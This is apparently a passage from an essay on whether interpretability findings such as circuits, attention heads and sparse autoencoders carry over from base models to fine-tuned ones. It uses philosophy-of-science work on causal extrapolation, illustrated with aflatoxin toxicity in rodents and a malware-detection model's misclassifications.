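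For circuits, the circle is that if you run a full circuit search on the tuned model to check that the base model's circuit is still there, you no longer need the base model's circuit. Steel proposes avoiding this by comparing only the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, preferably late ones. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers found that the first phase of processing the poison is similar in mice, rats and humans, but that in the second phase mice break it down very effectively, while rats and humans don't. They could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without tracing the whole process in humans.

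Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why comparing a late stage is enough. If every effect of a cause has to pass through one stage just before the outcome, any earlier difference either shows up there or doesn't affect the outcome. In Fetterman's models, comparing the early head and the layer 12 heads would have suggested that the circuits were alike. But the signal just before layer 13 differed, staying on the malicious side in Llama for rewritten scripts that Foundation-Sec got wrong.

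Fetterman also proposes a check that uses only the original scripts. It blanks out the suspicious command in each script and compares how the two models' confidence changes. For `Invoke-WebRequest`, Llama's confidence that the script was malicious fell by 1.60 on average, while Foundation-Sec's rose by 1.13. This flagged the command whose short form later fooled the model. But the check would have failed to predict most of the 19 misses, because 15 involved other commands, and none of those showed such a clear reversal.

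Khosrowi distinguishes three ways in which two systems can differ: in the values of the variables, in the strength of the causal relations, and in which relations exist. Overlap in heads is mainly evidence about the third. Predicting the size of an effect also requires the other two. For the context heads, these are the rate at which the tuned model follows false statements and how strongly the heads affect that rate. Measuring the rate takes one run over the prompts, and measuring the heads' effect takes several more, with the heads suppressed at a few strengths. Both take much less compute than a new circuit search.

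A track record may sometimes be enough for a prediction. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, suggests that some extrapolations may be sound without comparing stages. Sparse autoencoders from a base model have worked on most of the tuned versions that researchers have tried, so it is reasonable to expect them to work on the next one. There was also a warning sign in the known failure, since fine-tuning had changed the weights of the first Gemma 2B unusually much. Anyone with both sets of weights can check for such a change in minutes.

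Predicting the effect of future training is harder because the later model doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi calls this *predictive* extrapolation and gives the example of free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Data from a region that has never had nets can't show which will happen there. Further training raises a similar difficulty, and it also changes the system itself. Steel warns that an intervention can alter the structure that made the old generalisation true. Even a perfect map of the base model's circuit may therefore be wrong after a thousand more training steps.

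As a partial remedy, Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process in the target, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. A developer can do something similar by briefly training a copy of the model on the planned data and testing the circuit at several checkpoints. The pilot has to be long enough to show delayed decay, because in Luo and colleagues' experiments an ability began to decay only well after the behaviour had disappeared.
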